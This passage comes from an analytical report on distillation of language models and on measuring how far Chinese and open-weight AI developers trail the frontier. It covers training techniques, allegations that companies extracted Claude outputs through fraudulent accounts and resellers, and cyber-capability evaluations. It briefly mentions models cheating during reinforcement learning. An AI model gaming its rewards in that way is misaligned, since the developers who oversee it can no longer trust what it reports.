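Here q is the probability that the student gave to that token. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's whole list of probabilities:

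distillation loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's.

For example, suppose a training text says that someone had toast for breakfast. The teacher gives "toast" a probability of 50%, "eggs" 30% and "cereal" 20%. The student gives "toast" 80% and the other two 10% each. Ordinary training would push the student's estimate for "toast" even higher, because that is the word in the text. Distillation would push it down towards 50% and push "eggs" and "cereal" up towards 30% and 20%, so the student learns about all three words from one sentence. The student's distillation loss is 1.26, and it would fall to its minimum of 1.03 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

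Developers can also adjust how much the teacher's less likely tokens influence the student. They divide both models' raw scores by a number called the temperature, τ, before calculating the probabilities, and multiply the loss by τ² to compensate. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, which gives these tokens more weight.

The second technique needs only text from the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers, usually filters out bad ones, and uses the ordinary loss to train the student to predict the remaining answers. The answers are most valuable when they include the teacher's reasoning, which is one reason companies now hide or summarize it. Journalists usually mean this technique when they write about distillation, although researchers often call it training on synthetic data.

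In the third technique, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them. The developer can use the grades to choose which answers to train on, or as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts this as distillation too, since the teacher's judgment shapes what the student learns.

| Technique | What the teacher provides | Can a customer of a closed model do it? | Can anyone do it with an open-weight teacher? |
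|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every possible next token | No | Yes |
| Training on answers | Text | Yes, though often without the full reasoning | Yes |
| Using the teacher as a judge | Grades or comments | Yes, but at a high cost for large runs | Yes |

Customers can't train a model to match a closed model's probabilities because its API doesn't reveal them, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Any paying customer can technically use the other two techniques, although the terms of service generally forbid using the model's answers to build a competing model.

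Cost and speed limit the use of a leading model as a judge. Lambert recalls that one company's final reinforcement learning run involved 20 to 40 million attempts at tasks. If grading an attempt cost 50 cents, grading 30 million would cost $15 million, and a slow model could hold up the whole run. Developers therefore tend to use a smaller judge on their own hardware.

Leading developers have more options when they distill their own models. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (Hugging Face, 2026) lists on-policy distillation among the techniques they use. In this method, the student writes the text and the teacher provides probabilities for each token. A follower needs access to those probabilities, so it can use the method with its own models or open-weight ones, but not with Claude or GPT.

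### What students learn from their teachers

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT seemed more successful than they were. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained three open models, with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better.

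But the imitation models did no better than the original models on tests of knowledge and coding, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. The imitation models had learned to write confident, well-organized answers in ChatGPT's style, and the crowd workers often missed the factual errors in them.

Narrow imitation worked much better. When the team trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question, the model's accuracy on similar questions rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. This difference matters for security because someone who wants one dangerous skill doesn't need to match the teacher at everything else.

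The finding about broad imitation is now mostly of historical interest. Students start from much stronger models and train on far more data, which often includes step-by-step reasoning. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture accompanying Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists about 10 million tokens in a well-known public dataset from 2023 and about 10 billion in one from 2025.

DeepSeek used the newer approach to distill R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, training them on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. A footnote in Epoch AI's essay suggests that the students were trained to match R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on the text, which outsiders can also do. Epoch AI compares the results on three tests: AIME (hard competition mathematics), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

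| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scores about nine-tenths as high as R1 on AIME, even though R1 has far more parameters (671 billion, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token). The smallest student gets most of R1's score on MATH but only about a third of it on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, its score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

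The apparent compute saving from distillation depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. Neither estimate measures how much compute distillation would save a company that wants to match a frontier model on all tasks.

Two other comparisons cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the process, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. That figure also excludes the compute used to run the teacher models. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the team used millions of GPU hours to produce synthetic data.

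OpenAI's distilled "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than its main models. When people compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, they preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially ones that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

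The most careful experiments tested the original technique. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They varied the size of both models and the amount of training data for each, then measured the student's error in predicting ordinary text.

With enough data and compute, a student model trained in the ordinary way did at least as well as a distilled one. Distillation was more efficient only below a certain compute budget, which grew with the size of the student, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer that would have to train a teacher for just one student would do better to train the student directly. A follower doesn't have to train a teacher because one already exists, as in the DistilBERT example.

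A better teacher can also produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher improved, its predictions became harder for the student to match, and past some point the student's performance declined. They call this the capacity gap. They studied models far smaller than today's frontier and measured only how well the student predicts text, so their numbers don't carry over directly to Claude or Kimi. But people who train reasoning models on sampled answers report something similar. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. One of the best public collections of reasoning examples still comes from QwQ-32B, an old model by current standards, and attempts to build a better one with stronger teachers have mostly failed.

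Anthropic is more impressed by distillation. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, says distillation produced large gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools in the company's own experiments. It also says a student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects. If so, a teacher that refuses dangerous questions could still pass on much of the reasoning needed to answer them. But the report gives no figures for either result, so outsiders can't tell how large the effects are.

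### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

Developers typically use distilled answers early, in supervised training on examples of good behavior. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. According to Lambert, Z.ai's GLM-5, for example, went through one supervised stage and then three rounds of reinforcement learning.

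Reinforcement learning works best when a model learns from its own attempts, because those contain the mistakes it makes. A perfect solution from Claude doesn't show a weaker model how to recover from a mistake that Claude would never make. A follower therefore can't simply buy these attempts from someone else. Producing them is most of the cost of reinforcement learning, so a follower that uses distillation still has a large compute bill.

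Distilled examples can still greatly reduce the compute needed to start the process. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts give it one success to learn from. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in ten, the same compute gives it 100 successes.

Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that a teacher model's answers are useful but replaceable. A developer without a teacher can generate many answers with its own model, keep the good ones and train on those, although this uses more compute. It can also pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do on a large scale. Beren thinks the harder problems are building a wide range of tasks, checking answers reliably and preventing the model from cheating. A teacher's answers don't solve any of these. Zyphra trains on the outputs of other companies' models, so Beren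 has both a stake in the debate and experience with the technique.

Reinforcement learning also lets a student model surpass its teacher. A model that only imitates tends to copy the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. But when a computer can check whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct, the reward doesn't depend on the teacher, so the student can keep improving.

A student model can also outperform its teacher without reinforcement learning. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, students predicted text better than the teachers they learned from. For a time, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

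A follower can surpass a particular teacher model much more easily than it can surpass the company that made it. By the time the follower has collected the teacher's answers and trained a model on them, the leader usually has a newer model. The leader can also learn from its unreleased models, which a follower that relies on distillation can't do.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it said the companies had got around this through resellers. It said they mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools, and that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it had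 identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms.

In June, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted about 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, it named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

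| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
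| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's answers. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a large scale (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

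None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba didn't reply to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that distillation was a common technique and that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors.

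Distillation is common outside China too. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and Nvidia's Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. The article argues that the real offense in the Chinese cases is using false identities and evading safeguards, and that calling this "distillation" unfairly taints an ordinary research technique. That distinction is reasonable when judging the companies' conduct, but it doesn't change how much their models improved.

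### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

The number of exchanges gives some idea of how much the companies could have learned. Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3's supervised training used about 20 billion. Lambert concluded that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made almost no difference.

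On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to at least 1.5 trillion tokens. But these totals overstate the training data because some exchanges had other purposes. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research software, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the customer requests it passed on.

Kimi K3 became the main test case for distillation. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several researchers objected that there was no evidence for US claims that Moonshot had built the model by distilling American ones. Lambert agreed, writing in Interconnects in July that distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree".

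Lambert has several reasons for thinking so. Reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance, and distillation contributes less to that stage. Moonshot also became more efficient through better architecture and data, which explains part of the improvement. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Fable 5, came out only 37 days before K3, which probably left too little time to learn from it. Finally, nobody has matched K3 by training on its answers, though anyone could if training on a strong model's answers were enough.

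The last point is a good argument that distillation isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that K3 would have been as good without distillation. The timing argument is also incomplete, because Moonshot didn't need Fable. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot mostly collected answers from Claude Opus, some of them before K3 came out. Lambert was writing two months before Anthropic published those figures.

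In February, Lambert gave distillation more credit, writing that it was probably responsible for "a large portion" of the open models' ability to keep up, though he expected its importance to decline. An article in the online journal Just Security goes further, arguing that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The two positions are compatible, because distillation could have helped a great deal at one stage of training, and over one period, without being the main reason a particular model is good.

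Trends in benchmark scores can't settle the question. scaling01 found that since about autumn 2025, the leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. Distillation could explain this, but so could the lower cost of following other developers, more training aimed at well-known benchmarks, or looking only at the fastest-improving Chinese companies.

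A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on a leading model's answers and once on an older open-weight model's. In their podcast, Lambert and Brand doubt that anyone will publish such a comparison for a frontier model, because the developer would have to reveal how it got the answers. The claim that Chinese companies used Claude on a large scale is therefore much better supported than any claim about how much they gained from it. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, while Lambert promotes open models and has built some with other models' outputs.

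The effect of losing access is equally uncertain. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, mostly for smaller independent companies, because larger ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Followers could also distill from open-weight models, which by mid-2026 were good enough to be useful teachers.

### Whether distillation can make up for a tenth of the compute

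Epoch AI tentatively concluded in April that distillation could give a follower nearly the same broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. For narrow skills, the reduction could be much larger. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because the Olmo and "mini" comparisons measure different things and neither isolates distillation.

Distillation could shorten the wait considerably even if it saves only part of the compute. Suppose that catch-up gains without distillation are 9× a year, the estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and that the follower's compute stays constant. By the earlier formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute takes about 13 months to match the leader's model. If distillation cuts the compute required fourfold, the remaining gap is a factor of 2.5, and the wait falls to about 5 months. The follower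 would also have to wait for the leader to release the model and then collect its answers, so it would save less time than this.

The clearest evidence against Epoch AI's conclusion would be a model that matched the frontier on a wide range of new tests, from a company that had a tenth of the leaders' compute and plainly relied on distillation. Kimi K3 doesn't qualify. It came close to the frontier, but scaling01 still put it several months behind, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute the company has. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese developers' access to chips grew substantially in the months before K3, partly through data centers in other countries. They also point out that Moonshot has far fewer customers to serve than OpenAI, which leaves a larger share of its chips free for training. K3 may have come close to the frontier more because the compute gap had shrunk than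 because distillation saved more compute.

Another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could narrow the gap if followers copied it quickly and it saved them more compute than it saved the leaders. But distillation would become less useful if leaders kept their best models to themselves or sold them only to selected customers, because followers would then have to train on the outputs of older or weaker models.

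## Measuring the gap between leading and trailing developers

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on July 16, 2026, had beaten Claude Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. scaling01 put the same model about six weeks behind on one index and about five months behind on another. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests, but people also use "behind" to mean several things.

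### Looking back and looking forward

The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the frontier stood where the trailing developer stands now. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the trailing developer will take to reach today's frontier. Let F(t) be the best score that any model has reached by date t, and T(t) the trailing developer's best score by then. The backward-looking gap b and the forward-looking gap f satisfy

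F(t − b) = T(t)

T(t + f) = F(t)

An analyst can work out b from past scores, but f is a forecast until the follower actually gets there.

If the follower retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay, both gaps equal that delay, even if progress is accelerating. They come apart when the leader speeds up and the follower doesn't. Suppose both have been gaining 10 points a year, with the follower 5 points behind, and the leader then starts gaining 20 points a year:

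| Time since the leader sped up | Leader's score | Follower's score | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 110 | 100 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 120 | 105 | 9 months | 18 months |

After six months, the follower needs twice as long to catch up, but the backward-looking gap hasn't changed, because it depends only on when the leader passed the follower's current level, not on the leader's progress since.

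A sudden jump has a stronger effect. If the leader gained 10 points from a single release, the backward-looking gap would stay at 6 months, while the forward-looking gap would grow from 6 months to 18, assuming the follower kept its old pace. If the follower can copy whatever produced the jump, as several companies did with reasoning models, it will catch up sooner.

News reports often give a third quantity, the difference in scores. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, compared with 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3%. Such figures can shrink while the gap in time stays the same. Suppose a follower is six months behind the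 leader and scores 80 on a 100-point test when the leader scores 90, a difference of 11%. If they later score 95 and 98, the difference is 3%, but the follower may still be six months behind.

### Nearest models and fitted trends

Developers release models weeks or months apart, so the frontier rises in steps, and a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leading model's score exactly. An analyst can get a range by counting the gap from the first frontier model that scored higher, which makes it look short, and from the last one that scored lower, which makes it look long. Alternatively, the analyst can fit one smooth line through the leading developers' best models and another through the trailing developers' best models, then measure how far apart in time the lines are.

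The nearest-model range uses real release dates and requires no assumption about the shape of progress, but it depends on so few scores that one lucky result can move it by months. Fitted lines average out some of this luck and show whether the gap is growing. However, they depend on the choice of curve and hide sudden breaks from the trend. scaling01 prefers fitted lines but reports both, because the lines could be unfair to a model as unusual as Kimi K3.

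### How far behind Kimi K3 was

Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Those models came out 49 and 37 days before it, respectively, a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The fitted lines, however, are 2.9 months apart.

Epoch AI had not yet published an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 estimated one in two ways. Converting the model's Artificial Analysis score gave 158.3. Calculating the ECI from individual benchmark results gave 155.5, which is the better estimate because it uses the benchmarks directly. Kimi K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

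Kimi K3 scored 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex, released February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released March 5. The nearest-model gap is therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months, though Kimi K3's score was much closer to GPT-5.3-Codex's.

| Measure | Nearest models | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI, looking back | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |
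| ECI, looking forward from Claude Mythos Preview | – | 8.6 months (Moonshot), 8.8 (Z.ai), 11 (Chinese frontier) |

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months understates the uncertainty because it assumes Kimi K3's score is exactly 155.5. The 90% interval for the score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. The scores Epoch AI published in May put GPT-5.2, released in December, near the bottom of that interval and GPT-5.5, released in late April, near the top. Kimi K3 could therefore have been about three to seven months behind on this index.

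The last row of the table concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7 but released only to selected users. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Moonshot's trend line reaches 161 on December 23, 2026, and the line for the Chinese frontier as a whole reaches it on March 7, 2027. The 90% interval for the March date corresponds to a gap of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

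These forward-looking figures are measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, while the five-month backward-looking gap is measured from Kimi K3's launch in July. The difference between them is therefore not evidence that Chinese developers were slowing down. From July, the remaining wait was about five to eight months. The longer figures are more useful for judging how long only a few developers have a capability, because they start when it first appeared.

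The forecasts may have put the catch-up a little too late. Raschka finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model, scores above Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. scaling01 puts Fable 5 at 160 on the ECI, almost level with Mythos Preview. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, this comparison mixes two indexes, and Kimi K3 looked closer to the frontier on the Progress Index than on the ECI.

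### Recent measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can hack. For its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

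AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best hacking model even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

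Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested a wider range of abilities. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and combined the results using item response theory, the method behind the ECI. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

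On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The hacking result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

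UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model was clearly behind the best American models, though the institutes didn't estimate the lag in months. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

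In September, CAISI assessed another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, and found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested the model and concluded that it could build complete, working exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. The two models may not be equally good at this.

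Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, GLM-5.3. On a version of the ECI that covers only hacking, the model's score in October matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

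Epoch AI's general estimate is shorter. In May, it calculated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the frontier since January. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because the frontier usually advances 14 points a year and would take almost seven months to gain 8. In the same data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Four months may therefore be slightly too low.

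In the newest measurement, Raschka counts how many days after the first closed model with at least the same Progress Index score became publicly available each major open-weight model's weights were released. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Measurement | Trailing model | What it compares | Backward-looking gap |
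|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | ECI | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months |
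| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days |

Some estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons give similar results mainly because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

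### Why the tests disagree

DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI found eight. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it didn't pick them to make the model look bad. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores, which makes a faulty setup an unlikely explanation. Some of CAISI's results show where the difference comes from:

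| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly secret | 46% | 63% | 79% |
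| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek's model is close behind on the first three and far behind on the others. Training aimed at well-known tests may partly explain this, since it helps less when the questions are secret, but the model also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. Difficulty probably matters too. The strongest models get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it can't measure how much better one is than another.

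A broader comparison in 2026 used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score threshold after a closed model had, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service and run Chinese models through other companies, whose versions sometimes work less well. Some of the "private" tests had also been partly exposed to closed developers. Even so, private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work, where training for the test can't help them.

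A developer can also look closer to the frontier than it is by choosing which results to report. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic ability. None tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. The results support the claim that Kimi K3 was near the frontier in coding, but not the broader claim that it was near the frontier in general.

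Independent indexes face the same problem, since someone has to choose what goes into them. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems, both areas where Chinese developers are strong, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that the new Kimi scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index. The same week, the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Astra shared first place on the ECI.

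The measured gap also depends on task length. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps, which may be why GLM-5.2 lagged further on AISI's long attacks. AISI treats its long-task result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

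None of these measures fully accounts for how much compute a model uses to get its score. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 thinks Claude Opus 4.8 is only about half that size and needs less text to reach an answer. Two developers whose models score equally could therefore have the capacity to run very different numbers of copies on the same chips, which would matter a great deal if they used the models for research or in a conflict.

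### Models that leaders have not released

Nearly all these measurements use release dates, but a developer can use a model before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that date would lengthen scaling01's forward-looking gaps from 8.6–11 months to about 10–12.4 months.

Limited releases create a similar problem. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so he dates this level of capability from the release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5, came out about five months later. But if Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, the delay was seven months from when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and more than eight from when Anthropic's employees got access to it.

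An unreleased model doesn't always affect the backward-looking gap. Mythos Preview didn't affect the gap for Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 was far less capable. That gap depends on when the leaders finished the older models that Kimi K3 did match. If OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex ready a month before releasing it, the true gap was a month longer than the gap measured from release dates.

Trailing developers also wait between finishing a model and releasing it, so only the difference in waiting time matters. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month to the gap. The difference could be much larger when a company holds back a model because it is dangerous. scaling01 suspects that this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent success. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had probably finished training stronger models that they hadn't yet released, so the best public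 models weren't improving while Moonshot caught up with them.

The choice of date matters for open-weight models too. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23, twelve days before it published the weights. The lag on the Progress Index was 52 days for Moonshot as a developer and 64 days for people who wanted to download a model that good.

### From data centers to home computers

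Most people can't run the best open-weight models on their own computers. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, while a high-end graphics card for home use has around 32. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 31 billion parameters, needs about 16 gigabytes at the same precision, so it fits easily on such a card.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. This lag and the open-weight lag are both measured from the frontier, so they shouldn't be added together. If both figures still hold, a new capability reaches open-weight models after about four months and home computers within about a year. The second figure is over a year old, and because it comes from benchmark scores, it probably has the same bias towards well-known tests.

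Anyone who can pay to rent chips doesn't have to wait for a model small enough to run on their own hardware. The consumer-hardware lag therefore matters most to people who can't afford to rent, or who don't want a cloud company to be able to see or stop what they are doing.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

The best evidence that the gap is shrinking is the fall in AISI's estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7, because AISI compared older and newer models on the same core set of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also suggests a shrinking gap. On one set of long hacking scenarios, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Barry's figure of 6–7 months in October doesn't suggest that the gap kept narrowing, but it comes from a different set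 of tests.

General measures have changed little. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months in October 2025, compared with four in May 2026. Raschka's lags at the time of release go up and down without a clear trend:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
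| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Some evidence suggests that the gap is growing. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since, but that comparison predates Kimi K3. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The scores published so far neither confirm nor refute that prediction.

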